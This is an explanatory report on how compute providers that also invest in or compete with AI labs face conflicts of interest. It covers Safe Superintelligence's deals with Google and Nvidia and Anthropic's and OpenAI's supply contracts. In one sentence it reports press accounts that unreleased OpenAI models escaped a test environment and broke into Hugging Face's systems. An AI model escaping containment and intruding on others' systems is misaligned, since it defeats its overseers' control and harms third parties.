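# Conflicts of interest when an AI lab's compute provider is also its investor or rival

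## Supplier, investor and rival: how the three roles conflict

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. They need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, and some of the best-known labs own little of it. They get it from compute providers, companies that supply specialised chips or the data centres that hold them. Several compute providers also own shares in the labs they supply, and several build models that compete with those labs' own.

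A single company can be a lab's supplier, investor and rival. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the big cloud companies' "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant". A provider in that position could use what it learns about a lab to improve its own products. It might also keep quiet if it noticed the lab doing something dangerous, because the lab is a paying customer and the provider owns part of it.

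### Why labs depend on a few compute providers

An AI model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Chips process a huge amount of text or other data, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the actual data and adjusting the weights. This often takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report on three alliances between cloud companies and labs, estimates that this equals about 112 million novels. Using a trained model to answer requests takes further computation, called inference.

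Ordinary computer processors are poorly suited to this work, whereas AI chips carry out many calculations in parallel. The two dominant kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU) and the tensor processing unit (TPU). The GPU began as a chip for computer graphics, and Nvidia is its main seller. Google designed the TPU specifically for AI. Amazon and Microsoft have also designed AI chips. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. For example, CUDA, the platform on which many developers write their code, works only with Nvidia's chips. A lab that has built its training code around one supplier's hardware therefore needs time to switch to another's.

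Few companies supply computing power to AI labs because it costs so much to provide. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the lab Anthropic, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Building the cluster of chips for a training run typically costs about ten times as much as the run itself, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing AI. The chips also need buildings, cooling, electricity and networks fast enough for thousands of them to exchange results constantly. Few companies can pay for all this in advance. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can, and The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* put their combined infrastructure spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

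The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the heaviest users of compute but own very little of the hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to compute equivalent to about 1.7 million units of a widely used Nvidia GPU, and Anthropic to about 1.2 million. SpaceX, which also develops models, has begun renting out capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

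A lab that rents cloud capacity instead of buying hardware runs its programs on machines that the provider owns, houses and maintains. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that under the common pay-as-you-go pricing, the provider bills for each GPU by the hour of use and charges separately for storage and network traffic. The provider therefore has a running record of how much computing the lab does, and it can also cut off the lab's access.

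A company that sells chips outright learns how many the lab ordered and when, plus whatever the lab tells it while asking for technical help. After delivery it sees much less, and its leverage over the lab comes mostly from future orders. This option is new for Google's TPUs. FTC staff wrote in January 2025 that customers could use them only through Google's cloud. In April 2026 Google's chief executive told investors that the company would begin delivering TPUs to selected customers' own data centres (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Some labs now both buy and rent chips. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's arrangement for up to a million TPUs covers 400,000 in finished racks and 600,000 rented through Google's cloud.

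### What counts as a conflict of interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 book on medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's health. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, typically money, and wanting it need not be wrong. The ethicist Michael Davis's "standard view" adds that the person must be in a relationship that requires judgement on someone else's behalf, a condition that matters a good deal for compute providers. Dudzinski quotes this view in *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, a review of the book of the same name.

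Neither definition mentions wrongdoing. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if she prescribes the right drug every time, because the term describes her situation. People in that position often answer that they would never let money sway them, or that others should judge their decisions instead of their shareholdings. The National Academies chapter responds to both points. Outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and an institution's motives are even harder to determine. The people affected by a decision often cannot assess it either, and those who can may do so only after the damage has occurred.

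Lawyers run into conflicts of interest constantly, and Davis and Johnston (2009) found in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* that the profession does not censure them for it. It censures lawyers who take the client anyway without dealing with the conflict properly. Likewise, calling Google or Nvidia conflicted does not accuse either of wrongdoing, and the FTC's staff report expressly does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

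Ordinary bargaining also falls outside the definition. A provider wants a high price and a lab wants a low one, but the lab can compare offers and negotiate, so it does not rely on the provider to set a fair price. A conflict of interest can arise when the lab has to trust the provider. If a contract lets the provider decide which customers get chips first during a shortage, and the provider's own AI division is also waiting for chips, the lab depends on a decision that the provider has reason to skew in its own favour. The same problem arises when the lab shares confidential plans so that the provider can build suitable data centres.

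### One provider, three roles

Companies often hold several of these roles at once. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted the relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had the most ties. The dataset misses private deals and over-represents companies that get a lot of press, so the exact ranking means little. Still, all three companies supply compute, invest in AI companies and appear on the study's list of 36 major model developers.

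To see what each role adds, suppose a cloud company, Northmoor, rents chips to a lab, Tern, for $2 billion a year. Northmoor owns no part of Tern and builds no AI models.

As a supplier, Northmoor wants Tern to keep spending. It wants to know how many chips Tern will need next year, whether Tern can pay and whether Tern is talking to other cloud companies. It uses the answers to plan data centres and set prices. It is reluctant to disclose anything about Tern, because customers choose providers partly for their discretion. If Northmoor told a government agency that one of Tern's training runs looked dangerous, it might lose the account and alarm its other customers.

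Now Northmoor pays $3 billion for a tenth of Tern. As an investor it wants Tern's value to rise, and it wants to know things no landlord needs to know: how the research is going, what revenue Tern expects, how long the cash will last. It learns some of this before it invests, while deciding whether to do so. It will use the information to decide whether to put in more money. It will happily publicise good news. Bad news has become more expensive, since a report that knocked a third off Tern's value would cost Northmoor $1 billion on paper, on top of any lost rent. (A real catastrophe at Tern would cost Northmoor its whole stake, so an investor does have some reason to want danger dealt with early. But its loss stops at what it put in, and the public's does not.)

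Then Northmoor launches its own model. As a rival, it gains from Tern's setbacks and from learning Tern's secrets, such as how Tern designs its models, which training methods work and when the next release is due. Even a list of Tern's failed experiments would be useful, because it would save Northmoor from paying to repeat them.

The shares give Northmoor some reason to leave those secrets alone, but a small stake is a weak deterrent. Suppose copying one of Tern's methods would earn Northmoor $300 million and reduce Tern's value by $1 billion. Northmoor owns a tenth of Tern, so it would lose $100 million on its shares and keep the entire $300 million gain. In general, if $s$ is the share the provider owns, $L$ the loss in the lab's value and $G$ the gain to the provider's own products, copying is profitable whenever $G > sL$, ignoring the risk of getting caught and any lost rent. The stake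 may also have let Northmoor see the method in the first place.

A supplier and an investor both lean towards silence, but a rival has reasons both to report a danger and to conceal it. It may be glad to see a competitor's training run stopped, and could be tempted to report a danger that is minor or imaginary. It could also prefer silence if it trains its own models in the same way and fears that regulators would investigate it next. Whichever motive is stronger, an agency that received a warning from Northmoor about Tern would have to ask what Northmoor stood to gain, so the provider's reports would be less believable as well as rarer.

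### Misuse of information and failure to report

Misuse of a lab's confidential information wrongs the lab, which therefore has a strong reason to watch for it. The lab has a contract and lawyers, and it can move its business elsewhere at some cost. However, it may struggle to prove that a rival's sudden improvement came from the lab's confidential files.

The people harmed by a failure to report have no part in the contract. If a training run produces a model that helps people make weapons, or one that its developers cannot control, the public suffers most of the harm. The lab and the provider may both do better, at least for a while, if nobody hears about it, and there is no injured customer to complain.

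The remedies also conflict with each other. A lab worried about misuse will want as few people as possible at the provider to see its work, and will want those people bound to secrecy. Stricter secrecy makes it less likely that anyone at the provider who could recognise a danger will see the evidence or feel free to pass it on.

On Davis's view, a compute provider has a conflict of interest in judging whether a customer is dangerous only if someone relies on that judgement. Where no law or agreement gives the provider this job, its silence about a dangerous customer may be regrettable, but it betrays no trust. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving providers the job by having them keep records on their largest AI customers, verify some of what those customers tell regulators, and report to the authorities where the law requires it. It also acknowledges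 that close ties between providers and labs complicate oversight. Such a reporting duty would turn the provider's commercial stake into a conflict of interest in the strict sense, because the public would depend on the provider's judgement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies' safety practices, recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the lab they audit. Northmoor's $3 billion stake would disqualify it. The rule does not apply directly to compute providers, because they do not certify that a lab is safe. But a government that counted on Northmoor's reports would be relying on a company with the kind of stake the proposal recommends against.

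A provider could keep quiet out of a duty of confidentiality as well as for money. The National Academies chapter distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two legitimate duties collide, and gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease and wants it kept private. A cloud company with no shares in the lab and no models of its own would face a similar conflict between its promise of confidentiality and the safety of other people. The lab's payments for compute and any stake the provider holds in the lab add a financial reason to decide in the lab's favour. If the provider cited confidentiality, an outsider could not tell whether it was keeping quiet because of that duty or because of the money.

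All this matters most for a lab that releases no product, because outsiders have no model to test and must rely largely on the lab's own reports. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable, since the companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. Once a model is on sale, academics, government testers, customers and competitors can probe it for dangerous abilities, and some will publish what they find.

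Models can also be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When a training run yields an alarming result but stays inside the lab, there is no outside victim, and the outsiders who might notice anything are mainly the lab's investors and compute suppliers.

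Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded in 2024 by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, is the leading example. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it would supply the lab with its newest systems and had invested in it, after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". The announcement describes the lab as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

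## Safe Superintelligence's dealings with Google and Nvidia

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024. A month later, he, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. They planned to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and to sell nothing until they had done so. GZERO Media quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI's "first product will be the safe superintelligence". By safe he meant "safe like nuclear safety", rather than the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. SSI promised on its website to make its AI more capable as quickly as it could without ever letting safety fall behind.

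SSI has to pay for chips even though it sells nothing, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that its founders had not made clear how they would pay their bills or earn their investors a return. Investors funded it anyway, largely because of Sutskever's record. In 2012 he helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success led many researchers to train large neural networks on GPUs. In 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue and no product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. SSI had published no research by the time the article appeared in late August 2026.

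### The TPU agreement and the first investments

In April 2025, Google announced at its cloud conference that SSI would use Google TPUs to "accelerate its research and development efforts", in the words of a Google blog post quoted by Data Center Dynamics (2025). The same week, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported, citing one unnamed source, that Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in SSI. Reuters could not determine the terms, and all three companies declined to comment.

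Two sources also told Reuters that SSI was doing its research mainly on TPUs, so Nvidia had bought into a lab that mostly used a competitor's chips. The agreement was part of a change in strategy for Google, which had originally kept TPUs for its own use and now wanted outside labs as customers. "The gravity is increasing dramatically over to us," said Darren Mowry, who manages Google's partnerships with startups.

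That summer Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever replaced him. "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do," Sutskever said in a statement that TechDefused reproduced. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an age of research after five years of scaling. He expected more data and computing power to bring further progress, but hardly another leap like those of the previous decade.

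### The deal of July 2026

Eight months later, Sutskever wanted to scale. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said in Nvidia's 27 July 2026 release announcing a long-term partnership with SSI. Nvidia had made a "substantial investment", and SSI would get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems. Together these would raise SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. SSI said in a post on X that it would "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Neither announcement gives a starting figure, so outsiders cannot tell from the tenfold rise whether SSI will have as much compute as the largest labs.

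The companies did not disclose the sum either. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that it was $5 billion in equity, citing one person briefed on the deal. The size of Nvidia's stake depends on SSI's valuation, which nobody has announced. An investment of $5 billion would buy about 14% of the company at a pre-investment valuation of $32 billion, the 2025 figure, or 5% at $95 billion.

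Some of the money will probably return to Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will repay the investment by purchasing GPUs. Suppose SSI spent $4 billion of the $5 billion on systems that cost Nvidia $1 billion to make. Nvidia would then have paid a net $2 billion for its shares. (If chips are scarce, though, Nvidia could have sold the same systems to someone else, and the discount is an illusion.)

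In the release, the two companies also commit to working together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, "leveraging SSI's unique insights into the future of AI". Unlike most supply agreements, which exchange hardware for money, this one also deliberately passes knowledge from SSI to Nvidia.

The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* presented the deal as a move away from Google's chips. This is the outlet's inference and may be right, but Nvidia did not mention Google or TPUs in its release, and SSI could in principle use both kinds of chip. It could even use Nvidia's hardware in Google's data centres, because Google's cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs. Nvidia's list of SSI's investors also omits Alphabet, though SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) still counts Alphabet among the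 backers. Nvidia introduces the list with the word "include", so it may be incomplete.

### What Google could have learned

Google owns Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models and competes directly with SSI to develop more capable AI. No public evidence shows that anyone at Google has seen SSI's research, but Google has almost certainly seen how much computing SSI used. When the TPU agreement began, Google offered the chips only through its cloud, so its billing records covered the computing used in SSI's experiments.

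A year of those records would show whether SSI was running many small experiments or had started one very large training run. A competitor could not learn the idea behind the run from them, but it would have warning that something was coming. SSI's engineers may have revealed more if they asked Google for help making their code run well on TPUs. Google may have kept all of this from DeepMind, but the terms on which it handles SSI's information are not public.

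Alphabet could have learned other things as a shareholder. Investors in private companies often negotiate rights to information, such as regular accounts and budgets, and sometimes a seat at board meetings. It is unclear whether Alphabet has any of these rights at SSI. Its stake is probably small. If it bought its shares in the $2 billion round of 2025, it got only part of the roughly 6% of the company sold in that round. A stake that small would do little to deter a company of Alphabet's size from using a valuable method of SSI's.

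Shareholders can also apply pressure. SSI's founders promised a lab free of product cycles, and Sutskever said it would avoid a "competitive rat race". By August 2026, according to Globes, some investors were pressing him for progress towards a launch. Globes lists Alphabet and Nvidia among the backers but does not identify the investors pressing him or explain how it knew. Alphabet's interests conflict, because a successful launch would make its SSI shares more valuable but also give DeepMind a stronger competitor.

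### What Nvidia saw and what it could do with it

Nvidia says it obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before entering the partnership. It has not said whether its staff read a summary of results, tried a model or examined code. A summary would be enough to judge whether the work was promising, while the code would mean Nvidia could reproduce it. Nvidia also has not said who looked, for how long, or what they promised to keep secret.

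Nvidia competes with SSI by publishing Nemotron, a family of models that anyone can download, but it has less reason than Google to want SSI's product to fail. Nvidia makes its money mainly from chips, and free models help to sell them.

SSI has more cause to worry about Nvidia's other relationships. Nvidia sells chips to most of SSI's competitors and owns shares in several, including OpenAI and xAI. In *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, 卜 compares the SSI deal with Nvidia's March 2026 deal with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by another former OpenAI executive, Mira Murati. Even without copying any files, an Nvidia engineer who learns at SSI that an approach works may steer another customer towards it, perhaps unintentionally. Nvidia could also design its next chip to suit SSI's methods and then sell that chip to everyone.

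SSI agreed to the joint platform work, so it presumably accepts sharing some insights with Nvidia. But it would be hard to separate the insights SSI meant to share from those Nvidia gained while deciding whether to invest.

One rumour, if true, would give Nvidia another conflict of interest. In August 2026 Globes reported speculation that SSI had built a model that updates its weights as it reads, whereas existing models stop learning when training ends. SSI had not confirmed this. The article suggests that such models could be more efficient and could reduce the number of processors AI companies need. Nvidia would then own part of a lab whose success hurt its main business. Early knowledge of the method would also be very useful to a chip maker planning several years ahead.

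The announcements and press coverage do not give the exact size of Google's or Nvidia's stake in SSI, the information rights attached to either stake, or the confidentiality terms. They also do not establish whether SSI still uses TPUs.

### Due diligence or inspection

Anyone investing $5 billion in a company first conducts due diligence, which usually means reviewing its accounts, contracts and customers. SSI had no revenue or product, so there was little to examine except its research. On this view, the "rare access" was less special than the phrase suggests, because any large investor would have insisted on it.

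Two people briefed on the matter told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks. That is long enough for specialists to go through experimental results and question the researchers, but probably not to test a model thoroughly and independently. Nvidia had reportedly been a shareholder since 2025, so it may already have known something about the work.

The episode may also be evidence that outsiders can inspect a secretive lab when money depends on it. SSI can no longer easily refuse outside inspection on the ground that its research is too valuable to show anyone, because it opened its work to a company that supplies its competitors, invests in them and publishes its own models. An inspector with no shares in any lab and no models to improve would pose less of a commercial threat.

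Another SSI investor may have had similar early access. In August 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model, which he called the most important release of the year. He did not name it. 机器之心 reported that scattered clues pointed to SSI and thought early access plausible because the firm is an SSI investor, but nobody had verified that the model was SSI's.

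Both interpretations of Nvidia's access can be true, since due diligence is a kind of inspection, but it is a poor substitute for a safety inspection. Nvidia needed to know whether SSI's methods would keep improving with ten times the compute. A safety inspector would ask what the resulting model could help a criminal do, whether SSI could control it, and whether a thief could steal its weights. The two would read many of the same experimental results, and an investor in a company that promises *safe* superintelligence has some commercial reason to ask about control. But an investor would welcome a sudden jump in ability that a safety inspector might treat as a warning.

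SSI could also choose what to show Nvidia. An investor can walk away if it dislikes the answers, which gives it real leverage, but it cannot search for results the lab has left out. Nvidia also looked before SSI had the new hardware and could begin the larger training runs the deal was meant to make possible. Small experiments may not predict what a model trained on far more compute will do, so an inspector concerned with danger would need to come back during the larger runs. Nothing in the release suggests that Nvidia has a right to do so, although the joint platform work should keep its engineers in contact with SSI.

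In return for giving Nvidia access to its research, SSI got money and the newest chips. A safety inspector can offer neither and may bring delays or bad news. Nvidia's access is therefore good evidence that a lab can show guarded research to an outsider, but much weaker evidence that a lab would volunteer to show it to an inspector. A lab would need some other pressure to do that, such as a law.

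### What the companies have published about SSI's safety

Neither Google nor Nvidia appears to have published an assessment of SSI's safety. Nvidia wrote in its release that SSI had been pursuing a research direction "to unlock a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", where "aligned" means acting as people intend. This describes SSI's goal. The release contains no test results or safety standard that SSI had to meet, and Nvidia did not claim to have examined safety. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but the release has no such passage. The part of Google's 2025 announcement that Data Center Dynamics quoted also gives only SSI's aim, "building a safe, superintelligent AI".

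No known law or agreement required Google or Nvidia to assess SSI's safety for the public, and confidentiality terms may have prevented them from publishing what they knew. Nvidia's $5 billion investment shows at most that it found the research commercially promising and saw nothing that deterred it, though a casual reader could take the investment as a sign that someone competent had checked SSI's safety. If Nvidia had seen something alarming and declined to invest, the public would probably have heard nothing, because there would have been no partnership to announce.

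## Ties between the largest labs and their compute providers

SSI and its partners have published very little about their terms. Anthropic had to disclose far more before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US financial regulators on 26 October. The filing and its amendments are the fullest public record of how a frontier lab deals with its compute providers. OpenAI has made no such filing, so most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from its partners.

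Estimates of the labs' compute commitments vary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed compute contracts by the market-news site AIStockWire, put OpenAI's at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. The tally counts contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits. Anthropic listed $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments in early November, apparently a wider category. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), $214 billion of that was subject to cancellation rights or unmet preconditions.

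### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. PPC Land reported that Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, after OpenAI restructured its ownership in October 2025. That is the latest confirmed figure, and OpenAI's later fundraising has probably reduced Microsoft's share. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

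Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remain OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" through 2032, though other companies can now obtain one too. Microsoft therefore has a contractual right to use OpenAI's models and no need to copy them secretly. It is also developing its own frontier models, called MAI, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presents as direct competition for OpenAI.

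Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods is less clear. The October 2025 agreement, as announced by OpenAI (2025), gave Microsoft a right to research, meaning "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". The right would last until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), or through 2030, whichever came first. Models meant only for internal use counted as research.

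Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's confidential research methods under the 2025 terms and may still have one. Willison (2026), a software developer, compared the companies' successive announcements and found that they reaffirmed the AGI process in February 2026. In April, Microsoft mentioned neither research methods nor the expert panel. The research right may simply continue. But Microsoft also announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would no longer depend on its technological progress, which suggests that the companies were removing AGI as a trigger from their contract. The research right relied on the same trigger, so they may have dropped the right or given it a fixed end date.

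Amazon is now tied to OpenAI as well. In February 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Amazon's cloud business also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic at $248 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

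### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's shareholders

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the offering. Amazon also holds notes that can convert into more shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but an ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive prevents this for now.

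None of these shares carries an ordinary vote. According to Anthropic, "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally choose a majority of the board. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025, based on court filings, that Google had no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

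*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the documents Anthropic filed. An investor's right to see a company's private accounts usually lapses when the company goes public, because it must then publish its accounts.

Amazon and Google can learn more from their other contracts with Anthropic. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in further financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon must therefore know how much of its capacity Anthropic is taking, and when. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google's further financing depends on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in its compute agreements with third parties. Google presumably has to learn something about Anthropic's dealings with other suppliers to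 check whether those conditions are met. Anthropic blacked out the capacity units and revenue targets in the published contracts, but Amazon and Google have the originals.

Under its supply contracts, Anthropic must pay Google a minimum of about $121.3 billion over roughly seven years to July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". It must also pay Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. Passing Anthropic's secrets to a rival team might count as a serious breach if the contract forbids it, but Anthropic would first have to prove that it happened.

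### Anthropic's warnings about its suppliers

A company selling shares in the US must warn buyers about the main risks to its business. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lichtenberg quotes a more specific warning from the prospectus that cloud providers might prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". He also quotes a warning that the providers might gain insight into Anthropic's operations that could inform their own competing efforts.

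Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are not evidence that Amazon or Google has done any of this. They do show that Anthropic does not think its contracts fully protect it from these risks. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into such partnerships as its chair, told Axios that the investment stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

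Amazon, Google and Microsoft also learn about Anthropic's business by selling Claude. Many customers use Claude through an account with one of these companies, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that such sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, and made up 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A Google sales manager with access to that information could use it to price Gemini, although no public evidence shows that anyone at Google has done so.

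The other companies' accounts disclose less about these ties than Anthropic's filing does. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared that filing with everything Anthropic's partners had filed that year and found that Alphabet referred to Anthropic only as "a private company". Anthropic's sections on major shareholders and related parties also omit Amazon and Google, because those sections cover holders of voting shares. Non-voting shares limit an investor's control over a lab, but here they have also made the relationship a little less visible.

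### SpaceX and Nvidia

SpaceX owns xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, and rents computing power to Anthropic from its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. SpaceX described the original deal in its share-offering document (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, three years would cost $45 billion.

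The companies have since expanded the deal. According to Anthropic's October filing, the total is up to $120.5 billion, and payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during the two initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90-day rule applies. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, while the Google and Amazon commitments are minimums.

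No public record shows SpaceX owning any part of Anthropic. It was not among the seven suppliers that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the offering. SpaceX could in principle still hold non-voting shares without appearing on the list of major shareholders.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. The next month it announced an investment of undisclosed size in Thinking Machines Lab, which agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, or 0.91% of the company.

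The main ties at the start of December 2026 were:

| Provider and lab | Compute supplied | Equity held | Provider's competing models | Published rights to technology or information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $250bn Azure commitment | About 27% in October 2025, probably less now | MAI | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032; present right to research methods unclear |
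| Amazon and OpenAI | About $138bn, including 2 GW of Trainium | Planned investment of $50bn | Nova | Distribution of the Frontier agent platform |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Plan for at least 10 GW of systems | $30bn in the February 2026 round | Nemotron | None known |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110bn to April 2036 | 14.6%, non-voting, plus convertible notes | Nova | Sees prices and terms on its own marketplace |
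| Google and Anthropic | At least $121.3bn to July 2033 | 13.4%, non-voting | Gemini | Sees prices and terms on its own marketplace; no board seat or observer as of 2025 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | At least $47.2bn to June 2033 | $1bn bought at the offering, plus an earlier investment | MAI | Sees prices and terms on its own marketplace |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Up to $120.5bn into 2029, cancellable from early 2027 | None known | Grok | None known |
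| Nvidia and Anthropic | GPUs, largely through cloud companies | 0.91% | Nemotron | None known |
| Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab | At least 1 GW of systems | Undisclosed | Nemotron | None known |

### Investments that return as compute purchases

Several of these investors get some of their money back as payment for computing, which people call circular spending. Amazon's $15 billion facility is a clear case, because Anthropic can draw the money only as it takes up capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon.

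Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, has a more direct arrangement with Anthropic. It leases chips to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years and has agreed to accept IOUs for up to $42 billion of the rent. Rijo reports that the IOUs normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying each quarter. Anthropic receives no cash under this arrangement, but it can use the chips now and pay the deferred rent later.

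Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases, and this can benefit both sides. The lab gets chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, while the supplier gains a customer and may profit from its shares in the lab. But the supplier's sales then look like independent demand, even though its own investment paid for part of them. If the lab fails, the supplier loses both a customer and the value of its shares.

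Only part of Anthropic's spending with Amazon and Google can be circular, meaning paid for with their own investments. Amazon's $18 billion is about 16% of the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, and Google's $33 billion is about 27% of the minimum promised to Google. Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's minimum with Amazon is $11 billion a year, so one $5 billion instalment would cover less than six months. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

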